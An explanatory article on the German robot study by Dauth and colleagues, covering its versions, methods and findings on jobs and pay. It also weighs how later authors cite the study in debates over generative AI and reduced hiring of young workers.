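# How the German robot study by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues is used in debates on AI and jobs

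## What the German robot study measured and found

The German robot study is a research project on how industrial robots changed jobs and pay in Germany between 1994 and 2014. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that does several manual tasks, such as welding or assembly, without a human operator. The researchers were the economists Wolfgang Dauth, then of the University of Würzburg and the Institute for Employment Research (IAB); Sebastian Findeisen of the University of Konstanz; and Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf.

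Writers also cite the study in discussions of generative AI, which can do parts of cognitive work by producing text, code, images or other content. They use it to support the claims that automation can affect employment through reduced hiring instead of layoffs, and that labor institutions such as unions and dismissal rules shape who loses out. How accurate a citation is depends partly on which version of the paper the writer used, because the authors changed some of their findings between versions.

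### Three versions

*German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017) reported that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs, roughly 275,000 in all, and that new service jobs made up for the loss. It described the manufacturing decline as "solely driven by fewer new jobs for young labor market entrants." An August 2018 revision, *Adjusting to Robots*, kept the word "solely." The 2021 journal article, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, is more guarded, stating that the burden "mostly falls on young workers just entering the labor force."

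"Solely" rules out any loss among incumbents, the workers who already held a manufacturing job in 1994, but the 2021 tables show that incumbents fared worse once they left their original employer. A careful citation therefore uses the later wording, "mostly", and says that entrants (people who took a first job after 1994) bore most of the adjustment.

Other results changed too. The first two versions used a conversion table to spread the robot data over 72 industries, while the 2021 article used German records that matched the 25 industries in the robot data directly. The estimated loss per robot fell from 2.11 manufacturing jobs in 2018 to 1.7 in 2021. In 2018 Dauth and colleagues wrote that workers who stayed with their employer accepted lower wage growth in return for stability. In 2021 they found instead that such workers moved into better-paid occupations and earned more at their original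 plant. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that German workers gave up pay for security is relying on a result that Dauth and colleagues no longer report.

### Data and design

The employment figures come from social security records, which cover all private-sector employees but leave out civil servants and the self-employed. For each worker, Dauth and colleagues counted the best-paid job held on June 30 of each year, treating a part-time job as half a full-time one. They added up these jobs by county, for a total of about 23.9 million full-time equivalent jobs across 402 local labor markets in 1994.

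The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body whose yearly survey of robot suppliers covers about 90 percent of the world market. Its definition of a robot excludes single-purpose machines such as elevators and conveyor belts. The federation reports counts by country and industry but not by region, so the data do not show how many robots any one German county had.

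The authors filled the gap with a shift-share design, a method that combines national industry trends with each region's industry mix to estimate regional effects. For each industry they took the national increase in robots from 1994 to 2014 and divided it by the number of people who worked in that industry in 1994. They multiplied the result by the industry's share of a region's jobs in 1994, and summed over all 25 industries:

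$$\widehat{\Delta \text{robots}}_r=\sum_{j=1}^{25}\frac{\text{emp}_{jr}}{\text{emp}_r}\times\frac{\Delta \text{robots}_j}{\text{emp}_j}$$

Here *r* is a region, *j* an industry, and "emp" employment in 1994. The result is predicted robot exposure: the rise in robots per 1,000 workers that one would expect in a region from its 1994 mix of industries. Suppose car making added 100 robots per 1,000 workers nationally and every other industry added none. A region with a tenth of its workers in car making would then have a predicted exposure of 10. The calculation assumes that a car plant in one county installed robots at the same rate per worker as a car plant in any other. (AI exposure, a term in newer research, is a different kind of measure. It scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use it for.)

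Predicted exposure rose by 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers in the average region, but by fewer than 1.4 in a quarter of regions and more than 4.5 in another quarter. Car-making towns such as Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt had far larger increases than the rest.

A simple comparison of job growth in regions with high and low robot exposure could confuse the effects of robots with those of demand. An industry may buy robots because they have become better at its tasks or because German demand for its products is booming, and a boom changes employment whether or not anyone buys a robot. To separate the two, Dauth and colleagues used an instrument, which is a variable that should be related to German jobs only through its link with German robots. Their instrument was robot adoption in the same industries in Spain, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. If Italian and Swedish car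 makers also bought robots, the likely reason is that the technology had improved. The researchers first predicted German exposure from adoption in those seven countries, then related job growth to that prediction alone.

The argument is weak in one respect, because demand for cars can boom in several countries at once. In the 2018 version, Dauth and colleagues tested for this by dropping the four eurozone countries from the instrument, and the results barely changed. The instrument makes little difference in any case. In the article's online appendix, the estimate for manufacturing jobs is −0.44 percent without it, compared with −0.47 percent with it.

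The regressions also control for the age, sex, nationality and education of each region's workforce, the region's employment shares in nine broad industry groups, and the part of the country it is in. They further control for trade with China and Eastern Europe and for investment in information and communication technology, two other shocks of the period.

### Employment

Economists expect automation to have two opposing effects. Displacement is the fall in demand for workers whose tasks a machine takes over, and reallocation is the resulting rise in demand for workers elsewhere in the economy. Dauth and colleagues looked for displacement in manufacturing, where nearly all the robots are, and for reallocation in all other sectors. Their main estimates give the change over the whole 20 years for each extra robot per 1,000 workers.

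| | Change in employment | Conventional standard error | Shift-share standard error | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | +0.07% | 0.137 | 0.177 | +0.3 |
| Manufacturing | −0.47% | 0.160 | 0.293 | −1.7 |
| Other sectors | +0.72% | 0.327 | 0.458 | +2.0 |

The three percentages do not add up because each has a different base: all jobs, manufacturing jobs and non-manufacturing jobs. The last column comes from a second set of regressions, in which Dauth and colleagues measured employment as a share of the population. The figures in that column do sum to the total, with 1.7 manufacturing jobs lost and 2.0 other jobs gained per robot.

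Exposure in a region at the 75th percentile was higher than in one at the 25th by 3.1 robots per 1,000 workers, so the more exposed region would have had about 1.4 percentage points less growth in manufacturing jobs over two decades. Manufacturing employment in the average region fell by 9.7 percent over the same years. On these estimates, robots account for a modest part of the difference in manufacturing job growth between German regions.

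A standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could be due to chance. The estimated loss in manufacturing and the gain elsewhere are both larger than that by the conventional standard errors. Those standard errors account for neighboring counties sharing good and bad years, but not for similarities between distant counties. Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt are hundreds of kilometers apart, but both depend on the car industry, so a bad year for car sales hurts both. Treating them as independent evidence makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

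Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales proposed a correction for this in 2019, and Dauth and colleagues adopted it for the article. With the corrected shift-share standard errors, none of the three main estimates is clearly different from zero. The estimates for manufacturing and for the other sectors are each about 1.6 times their standard error. The estimate of 1.7 jobs lost per robot is no more certain, since a rough range of two standard errors either way runs from 3.9 jobs lost to 0.4 gained.

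The manufacturing estimate still stays negative when Dauth and colleagues leave out East Germany, redraw the regional boundaries or separate car-industry robots from the rest, and the estimate for other sectors stays positive. The losses also don't appear to continue an older decline, since manufacturing employment in West Germany had if anything grown faster between 1984 and 1994 in the regions that robots would later affect most. Without the control for information technology, the manufacturing estimate is −0.62 with a standard error of 0.311, right at the threshold of statistical significance. However, the manufacturing estimate shrinks to −0.13 if the period ends in 2007, before the global recession. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain. All these checks reuse much the same data, so they are not independent confirmations.

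Dauth and colleagues found no clear effect of robots on total employment, but summarizing this as "no effect" is likely to mislead, because they did not show that robots caused no net job loss. The estimate is +0.07 percent for each extra robot per 1,000 workers, and two shift-share standard errors on either side give a range from about −0.29 to +0.42 percent. At the average region's exposure of 4.6, that range runs from a loss of 1.3 percent of all jobs to a gain of nearly 2 percent. Total employment in the average region fell by 1.0 percent between 1994 and 2014, so the data are compatible with robots having caused a loss as large as the whole decline, or a gain that kept the decline from being worse. The population-share regressions, which are more precise for the total, give a range from 1.9 jobs lost to 2.5 gained per robot. The estimated total effect is also negative in some specifications,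 at −0.08 without the information-technology control and −0.11 with 258 larger regions in place of the 402 counties.

### Why the estimates give no national total

All these numbers describe differences between regions. If robots made German cars cheaper and households everywhere spent the savings on restaurants, restaurant jobs would grow in exposed and unexposed regions alike, and the comparison would miss this national gain. The comparison can also overstate national gains. If a robotized plant wins orders from a rival in another county, its region looks better partly because the rival's looks worse.

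Something similar may have happened with the service jobs. Dauth and colleagues split the 0.72 percent gain outside manufacturing by where the workers had been in 1994, and 0.21 of it came from people who had worked in a different region that year. Those workers count as growth in the region that received them, but some of them only moved within Germany and don't add to national employment.

Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that designs of this kind have well-known limits for measuring national effects, though they point to evidence that much of the adjustment to such shocks takes place locally. In early versions of the study, they calculated a national loss of 275,000 manufacturing jobs by multiplying about two jobs per robot by the 130,428 robots added in Germany over the period, a step the design does not support. In a footnote to the 2018 version, they noted that this calculation assumes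 robots affect the national level of employment, and that a model with economy-wide feedback would give a figure 10 to 15 percent smaller. The article contains no such total, and the earlier figure should not be cited as its finding.

### Pay

Regional averages are a poor guide to pay because if robots push the lowest-paid workers out of their jobs, the average wage of those who remain rises without anyone getting a raise. Dauth and colleagues therefore used data on individuals to study earnings. They took 720,562 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994, were aged 22 to 44 at the time and had been in their job for at least two years, and calculated each person's total earnings from 1995 to 2014. They measured exposure as the rise in robots per 1,000 workers in the industry where the person worked in 1994, even if the person later left it.

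On average, earnings hardly changed. Dauth and colleagues compared a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure (26.1 extra robots per 1,000 workers) with one at the 25th (5.5). Over the full 20 years, the more exposed worker earned about 3,357 euros less in total. That is 8.7 percent of one year's initial pay, or less than half a percent per year. The uncertainty is again wide, from a loss of roughly half a year's pay to a gain of more than a third of a year's pay.

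The small average effect combines a large gain and a large loss. More exposed workers earned more from their original employer, by about 43 percent of a year's initial pay, and less from all other employers, by about 52 percent of a year's initial pay. Part of the gain reflects retention, meaning that workers stayed with their original employer, in the same or a different occupation, and so collected more pay there. Those whose jobs ended through layoff, resignation or retirement (a separation) did worse if they had to look for work elsewhere in manufacturing.

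Occupation made a bigger difference than education. Over 20 years, machine operators in heavily exposed industries earned less than those in lightly exposed ones, by a total of about 41 percent of one year's initial pay, or about 2 percent per year. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. For managers, engineers and scientists, the estimates are positive but small and not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that robots "benefited" these groups is stronger than the evidence.

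The sample leaves out anyone older than 44 in 1994 and everyone who started work after that year, and it overrepresents people with steady jobs. It cannot be used to measure how robots affected young people who never got a manufacturing job.

### How later authors quote the result

The study can be summarized in opposite ways because the job losses and gains it found roughly cancel out. Rademakers and Zierahn-Weilage (2024), in *New Technologies*, a review of research on automation and jobs, cite it as a case where robots had no destructive effect in local labor markets, because service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, a study of Dutch firms that adopted robots, list it among the papers that find negative effects on production workers. Daron Acemoglu had earlier developed the regional method with Pascual Restrepo and used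 it to find job losses in the United States.

Both citations accurately report something the German study found. The review is about places and counts jobs, regardless of who holds them. The Dutch study is about people in particular kinds of work, and the German machine operators fit its description. A region can keep its number of jobs while the machine operators who worked there in 1994 end up earning less, since the new service jobs went mostly to young entrants and to people from other regions. A reader who sees only one of the two citations could easily take it for the study's overall conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention, a page earlier, that growth outside manufacturing compensated for the German losses, so their full introduction covers both findings.

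## Checking the claim that automation cuts hiring, not existing jobs

The claim that robots reduced hiring but spared existing workers comes from one table in the German study. Dauth and colleagues sorted each region's 2014 manufacturing workers into six groups by what they had been doing in 1994. The groups don't overlap, so their estimates add up to the study's overall manufacturing loss.

The last column below applies these estimates to two regions that each had 100,000 manufacturing jobs in 1994. One is at the 75th percentile of predicted robot exposure and the other at the 25th, a gap of 3.1 robots per 1,000 workers.

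| Situation in 1994 | Change in 2014 manufacturing jobs per robot per 1,000 workers | Shift-share standard error | Jobs in the more exposed region relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, still at the same plant in 2014 | +0.172% | 0.080 | +534 |
| Incumbent, at another manufacturing plant in 2014 | −0.250% | 0.123 | −776 |
| Not yet in the labor market (entrant) | −0.247% | 0.141 | −767 |
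| In another sector in the same region | −0.049% | 0.044 | −153 |
| Working in another region | −0.004% | 0.063 | −12 |
| Not employed | −0.088% | 0.041 | −272 |
| Total | −0.466% | 0.293 | −1,446 |

People from outside the region's manufacturing sector account for 1,204 of the 1,446 missing jobs, or 83 percent, and entrants alone account for 53 percent. The net loss among incumbents is only 242 jobs, because the 534 extra people still at their old plant offset most of the 776 missing from other plants.

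The 83 percent is a ratio of uncertain estimates, and Dauth and colleagues give no standard error for it. The estimate for entrants is about 1.8 times its shift-share standard error, so it could be due to chance. Both estimates for incumbents are slightly more than twice their standard errors. The study therefore provides somewhat better evidence that incumbents stayed at their plants than that fewer young people were hired.

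### What the breakdown leaves open

The claim that automation doesn't cut existing jobs is too simple, even for workers who already had jobs. About three quarters of the gain at the original plant came from people who had moved to a different occupation there. They stayed with their employer, but the jobs they held in 1994 may well have disappeared.

Dauth and colleagues interpret the shortfall at other plants as a sign that incumbents who left their plant had a harder time finding new manufacturing work, since industries with many robots needed fewer people. Part of the shortfall arises because a worker who stays at one plant can't also appear at another. But even if all 534 extra stayers would otherwise have moved to another local factory, that leaves a shortfall of 242 incumbents. They don't seem to have gone into local services, since slightly fewer people had moved from manufacturing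 to other sectors in the same region where exposure was higher.

The table also compares two dates and records no hires or layoffs in between. Someone a factory hired in 1998 and laid off in 2005 counts as a missing entrant, just like someone the factory never hired. A 50-year-old who lost a factory job in 1998 would probably have retired by 2014, so the table can't show that loss. This matters because Dauth and colleagues cite research by Bessen and others in which older workers in particular were more likely to leave firms that had invested in automation. They also say that robots set off no mass layoffs in Germany, which fits the hiring claim, but the table itself can't establish that claim.

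### Where the young workers went

The fall in the number of young people entering manufacturing doesn't mean that they were out of work. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the number of entrants outside manufacturing rose by 0.57 percent of 1994 employment there, which was more than twice as large as employment in manufacturing. In a region with 30,000 manufacturing jobs and 70,000 others, roughly the German average, this means about 74 fewer entrants in manufacturing and 397 more elsewhere.

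The gain is about 1.6 times its shift-share standard error, so it is no more certain than the loss. It may also include young people who came from other regions. Dauth and colleagues point out that the workers counted in the gain started their careers in services rather than moving there from manufacturing. More of them would otherwise have started in a factory.

Young workers' education changed as well. Among those aged 30 or under, the share with a university degree rose by about 0.3 percentage points in a region at the 75th percentile of robot exposure relative to one at the 25th, while the share with an apprenticeship fell by about the same amount relative to the less exposed region. Dauth and colleagues interpret this as young people adapting their education to the change in demand. But the figures cover people with jobs, so graduates moving to the region for work would have the same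 effect. The authors conclude that the overall effect on young people's welfare is unclear and could even be positive.

In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Marcin Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, cites the study as evidence that fewer young people are entering manufacturing. This is a fair use of the result, as long as readers don't take it to mean that young Germans ended up without work.

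### Evidence on generative AI in the United States

Several economists have found a similar pattern with generative AI. The most direct evidence on hiring comes from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, updated May 2026). They used the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million US workers at 281,111 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. The 10,433 adopters made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs.

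Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no such break.

Unlike the German table, the résumés show when people started and left jobs. From 2023 on, adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers per quarter, relative to other firms. Junior separations also fell by 1.1 per quarter, so a rise in layoffs or resignations can't explain the decline in junior employment. Some fall in separations is expected, since a firm with fewer junior workers has fewer who can leave.

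Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the hiring drop as about 80 percent, which is probably misleading. They divide the drop by 5.06 junior hires per quarter, which seems to be the average for all firms, and adopters are much larger than most firms. Adopters made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop is closer to 25 percent of their usual junior hiring.

The decline also started within months of ChatGPT's release, which is fast for automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over, because hiring less now is cheaper than laying people off later. They can't test this explanation directly, and they note that the decline may be temporary if firms expected too much of AI.

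Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations with high AI exposure had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable. Their 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19 percent. This is a difference in employment between groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive indicators, not causal estimates.

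Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, looked for the pattern in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They scored how much of each occupation's work AI could do before generative AI and how much it could do by 2026, then compared occupations by the size of the increase. A one-standard-deviation larger increase, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job, was associated with a fall of about 8 percent in the number of workers under 30 between early 2023 and early 2026. Most of the evidence for 2025 points to a smaller fall, of 3 to 5 percent.

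The decline was largest among young people without a college degree. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the estimate. Computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2 percent, even though young programmers feature in much of the public debate.

Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which Dominski and colleagues take as a sign of less hiring. The survey lists unemployed people under their last occupation, so layoffs would have raised the rate. People who were never hired would not be counted in it. But neither would young workers who moved straight to another occupation.

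To check this, the researchers linked the same people's answers from one month to the next. The results point toward less hiring, but they are imprecise:

| Monthly flow per 100 young workers | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All under 30, entering the occupation | −0.48 | 0.45 |
| All under 30, leaving the occupation | −0.21 | 0.52 |
| Under 30 without a degree, entering | −1.45 | 0.63 |
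| Under 30 without a degree, leaving | −0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the fall in entry among those without a degree is more than twice its standard error. For young workers as a whole, the range within two standard errors of the exit estimate includes a rise of about 0.8 per 100 workers a month, which is larger than the estimated fall in entry. These figures are consistent with the hiring explanation but can't establish it without the résumé data.

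Existing jobs were not entirely safe either. Unemployment among college graduates rose by 0.55 percentage points (standard error 0.20) for each standard deviation of added exposure. The unemployed graduates had worked in the exposed occupations and then lost or left their jobs.

Neither Hosseini and Lichtinger nor Dominski and colleagues cite the German robot study, so anyone who presents their results as confirming it is making a comparison that these researchers don't make. European evidence is more mixed, although Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, also found that Danish firms adjusted by hiring less rather than laying workers off.

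### Could something else explain the fall?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the sharpest rise in US interest rates in decades and as the technology sector began to contract. Many firms had also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022. Higher rates, the contraction or the earlier hiring could each have reduced junior hiring without AI.

Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have the least AI exposure. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that adopters had cut junior employment more than other firms in response to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021. This somewhat weakens the interest-rate explanation, but rate increases in that period were much smaller than those of 2022 and 2023.

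The technology sector probably does not explain the whole pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it after leaving out technology firms, and the estimate from Dominski and colleagues barely changed when they excluded computer and mathematical occupations. Office employers in general might also have hired too many people, so Dominski and colleagues compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as one office job with another. In that comparison, the decline among young workers was, if anything, larger.

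Other researchers, including Morgan Frank and colleagues, argue that jobs with high AI exposure had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. Dominski and colleagues ran their comparison on three-year periods that ended between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2022 and found no clear decline among young workers. Their result doesn't rule out a downturn that began later in 2022, but it is evidence against a long-running trend.

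Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and training a beginner remotely may cost an employer more. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. The change was smaller in Dominski and colleagues' data, where controlling for the change in remote work since 2023 reduced the estimated decline from 8.2 to 7.6 log points (a log point is about 1 percent for changes of this size). Controlling for both the initial level of remote work and its change reduced it to 4.7, with a standard error of 2.8.

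Remote work could therefore explain up to about half of the decline in these data, and the rest is no longer clearly different from zero. But the controls may remove some of AI's own effect, because firms' use of AI could change how much people work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their pattern held when they excluded occupations that people can do remotely. The fall in employment among young workers in exposed US occupations looks real, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it, but how much is still uncertain.

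### How to judge a hiring claim

Three questions help in deciding whether a study supports a claim of this kind.

- Did the researchers measure hires and separations separately? Suppose a firm has 100 junior workers and normally hires 20 and loses 20 each year. It will shrink to 90 if it hires only 10, but also if it loses 30. A count of workers can't distinguish the two. The German breakdown and the 16 and 19 percent payroll gaps are all based on such counts, so on their own they are weaker evidence about hiring than the résumé data.

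- Who is the comparison group? Occupations with below-average increases in AI exposure account for about two fifths of the decline that Dominski and colleagues estimate. Nursing is one example, where young employment held up while AI exposure rose little. A boom in hospital hiring would make office work look worse by comparison even if AI had done nothing. In the résumé data, young people whom adopters turned away may have taken jobs at other firms. That would widen the gap between the two groups of firms without any national loss of junior jobs.

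- Where do the people who were not hired go? The German study has a partial answer, in services and university degrees. Hosseini and Lichtinger report what happened to junior positions at firms, but not what became of the people who would have filled them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This makes a large wave of jobless graduates unlikely so far, but graduates could still be taking worse jobs than they would have had.

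### What happens to training

Even if every young person finds other work, the economy may lose out when beginners no longer start where they used to. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, presents a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, novices learn skills that are hard to write down by working next to an expert, and later become experts as skilled as the one they learned from.

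Suppose one of the best experts needs four novices to run a project, and automation reduces the number to two. The other two go to work for less skilled experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. Output rises immediately because machines do the routine tasks more cheaply and more experts are in business. But in the next generation, only two people have learned from the best expert instead of four. They train fewer people to that standard, so the best methods spread more slowly and growth can fall.

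Novices would gain from paying to stay with the best experts, but in the model they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. They can offer only their labor, which automation has made less valuable.

In Ide's model, the damage can occur even if entry-level employment doesn't fall, because it depends on whom novices learn from. It is therefore a misquotation to cite the model as predicting that fewer junior jobs will lead to a shortage of experts. Automation can also raise growth if it saves the best experts enough time to take on more projects, since they may then train more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but acknowledges that there is little data yet on where the affected junior workers end up.

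## Checking the claim that institutions decide who is displaced

The claim that labor institutions decide who is displaced comes from the conclusion of the robot study, where Dauth and colleagues argue that strong protections for incumbent workers shift displacement onto young workers and entrants.

Suppose a robot takes over the work of a welder in a German factory. Dismissing the welder is costly, and the works council, an elected staff body with a say in company decisions, can press management for an alternative. The robot has also made the plant more productive, which creates demand for work that robots can't do. Moving the welder into that work may then cost less than a dismissal. If the plant still needs fewer people overall, it can hire fewer beginners. Dismissal costs alone would not produce this result, because a plant with no other work would have to pay either an idle welder or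 the cost of the dismissal.

The article ends by extending the argument to AI, whose effects on workers "will also depend on the future design of these institutions." Citing this conjecture as a finding about AI overstates it. The study contains no data on AI, and in the next sentence the authors call for more empirical evidence on the question.

### Did firms keep their workers and retrain them?

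The evidence that incumbents stayed is fairly good. About three quarters of the regional retention effect came from changes of occupation, and Dauth and colleagues counted only moves between 54 broad occupational fields, not new job titles within a field.

Records of individual manufacturing workers show the same pattern and give a more precise estimate. Over 20 years, a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure spent 171 more days with the original employer than one at the 25th percentile. The estimate is about 4.5 times its standard error. Roughly 100 of those extra days were in a different occupation. As a check, the economists also looked at people who had worked in manufacturing in 1978, before most of the robots arrived, and found no clear relation between how long they stayed with their employer and how many robots their industry later installed.

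It is safer to cite the study as evidence that firms reassigned these workers than that they retrained them, because it has no data on training. Retained workers tended to move into occupations with higher pay, more graduates, more abstract tasks and fewer routine ones, though each of those four estimates is only 1.4 to 1.6 times its shift-share standard error. Dauth and colleagues add in a footnote that they found no evidence of incumbent workers going back to university. The workers may have taken a company course, learned on the job or moved to work they could already do.

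Retention also doesn't prove that dismissal rules or unions were the cause. An employer may want to keep people who know the plant even if the law doesn't require it. Dauth and colleagues raised this possibility and compared regions with strong and weak unions to investigate it.

### The comparison by union membership

The researchers took 1993 union membership figures from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey. The survey was too small to give reliable figures for single counties, so they calculated the share of members in 96 larger regions and split the regions at the median. This put 199 counties in the high-union group and 203 in the low-union group. They treat membership as a stand-in for several things that strengthen incumbent workers, including bargaining power and active works councils.

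The table gives the change in 2014 manufacturing jobs, as a percentage of 1994 manufacturing employment, for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. Shift-share standard errors are in parentheses. The last two columns follow from the published estimates, assuming errors in the two groups are independent.

| Situation in 1994 | High-union regions | Low-union regions | Difference | Standard error of difference |
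|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, still at the same plant in 2014 | +0.257 (0.121) | +0.128 (0.077) | +0.129 | 0.14 |
| Incumbent, at another manufacturing plant in 2014 | −0.260 (0.130) | −0.291 (0.120) | +0.031 | 0.18 |
| Not yet in the labor market (entrant) | −0.132 (0.138) | −0.422 (0.262) | +0.290 | 0.30 |
| All other groups | −0.121 | −0.170 | +0.049 | not available |
| Total | −0.256 (0.280) | −0.754 (0.543) | +0.498 | 0.61 |

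The retention effect was twice as large where unions were stronger, as expected if institutions decide who is displaced. Incumbents who left their plant did about equally badly whether unions were stronger or weaker. Dauth and colleagues take this as further support, since a works council can't protect someone who has already left.

By these estimates, entrants lost less than a third as much in high-union regions as in low-union regions. They should have lost more in high-union regions if protection moved the loss from incumbents to young people. In a region with 100,000 manufacturing jobs, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot exposure would mean about 410 fewer entrants with strong unions and 1,310 fewer with weak ones. Entrants' share of the total loss was about the same, at 52 percent in high-union regions and 56 percent in low-union regions.

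These figures fit better with the idea that protection limited the total loss than with the idea that it passed the loss on to the young. Both ideas appear in the article, whose introduction places the displacement mainly in regions with weak protection and whose conclusion describes a shift toward young entrants.

People from outside a region's manufacturing sector lost fewer jobs in high-union regions than in low-union regions, 0.25 percent compared with 0.59 percent, because the net loss was smaller. But they accounted for a larger share of that loss, 99 percent compared with 78 percent, because the gain and loss among incumbents nearly cancel in high-union regions. Protection may therefore have shifted a larger share of the loss onto outsiders.

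Every difference in the table is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced all of them. The two groups share many industries, so their errors may be positively correlated, which would make the differences more precise. But the correlation would have to be about 0.9 for the difference in retention or in entrants to reach twice its standard error.

Dauth and colleagues also warn that the split may not show the causal effect of unions, since the regions may differ in other ways, such as local preferences. Their results hold qualitatively when they control for the federal state. They found similar results in an earlier version of the article, which used the Social Democrats' vote share in the 1980s instead of union membership. This is somewhat reassuring, since the two measures are correlated at just over 0.5, but regions with many Social Democratic voters could differ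 from others in the same unmeasured ways as regions with many union members.

The table also can't show the effect of dismissal rules, because German dismissal law is federal and was the same in both groups. The comparison is further limited because predicted exposure doesn't reflect local differences in robot adoption. If plants with strong unions bought fewer robots than predicted, their regions would show smaller job losses even if unions protected no one from the robots that were installed.

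### Germany and the United States

Comparing countries seems more promising, because their dismissal laws do differ. In the United States, most employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason. Dauth and colleagues found a displacement effect in Germany about half as large as the one Acemoglu and Restrepo had found in the United States.

Even the gap in displacement is uncertain, because the German data can't rule out a loss of 3.4 manufacturing jobs per robot, twice the estimate.

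Dauth and colleagues consider the growth of service jobs in Germany the key difference between the two countries. Of the 0.72 percent gain outside manufacturing, 0.64 came from business services such as information technology, cleaning and security, and only 0.05 from hotels, restaurants and other consumer services. Worker protection doesn't obviously explain this growth, because job security for a machine operator doesn't create work at a cleaning company. Dauth and colleagues suggest that factories bought more services from other firms as they automated, and that some of this may be outsourcing. If so, part of the gain is work that factories used to do themselves.

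The two countries differ in more than their labor law. Germany exports more of what it makes, so cheaper production could bring in more foreign orders. About three quarters of the manufacturing workers in the German sample had completed vocational training, which may have made it easier to move them to other jobs. The industries that bought robots also differ, with carmakers especially important in Germany. A comparison of two countries can't separate these explanations, and it would be a mistake to credit the whole gap to unions or dismissal rules.

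### Does AI affect entrants more where protection is strong?

If strong job protection shifts displacement from experienced workers to beginners, firms using generative AI in countries where dismissal is easy should be letting experienced workers go as well. But the US payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used show a decline in employment only among the young, and the Danish firms that cut hiring instead of staff also work under fairly loose dismissal rules. Strong protection is not necessary for this pattern, since a firm anywhere can shrink by not replacing people who leave.

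Protection could still make the pattern stronger. If it does, the effect on young workers should be larger in Germany than in the United States, but so far there is little sign of this.

The most relevant German study is by Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* ("AI as a job killer for career starters?"). All three work at IAB, the institute that supplied the employment data for the robot study. They compared full-time employment since 2022 in occupations with high and low AI exposure. The institute's press release, IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), gives the results by age:

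| Age group | Employment growth in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | −1.2 percentage points |
| 30 to 39 | almost +6 percentage points |
| 40 to 64 | about +5 percentage points |

Only the youngest group did worse in occupations exposed to AI. The link between exposure and employment in this group is not statistically significant, although it has grown stronger over time. IAB attributes most of the decline in young people's employment to Germany's weak economy. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of young workers fell by 4.2 percent in occupations tied to struggling sectors.

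The researchers saw a possible warning sign in manufacturing and in occupations that don't usually require a degree, where higher AI exposure went along with falling employment among people in their twenties. The German public debate has mostly concerned young graduates instead. IAB doesn't connect these findings to the robot study in its press release, so a writer who presents the two as one story is adding the link.

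The German gap of 1.2 points is not comparable with the much larger figures of 16 and 19 percent reported for the United States. The American figures come from a different statistical model and are for 22- to 25-year-olds, while many Germans in their late twenties have been working for years. German firms may also have been slower to adopt AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), an analysis by the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), cites a survey in which only 24 percent of German establishments used generative AI in 2025, and 67 percent had no plans to. Adoption has since picked up, and the share of establishments using AI has almost quadrupled since 2024, according to an IAB article by Arntz, Matthes and Schlenker (November 2026). Employment data that end in 2025 would miss most of the effects of this increase.

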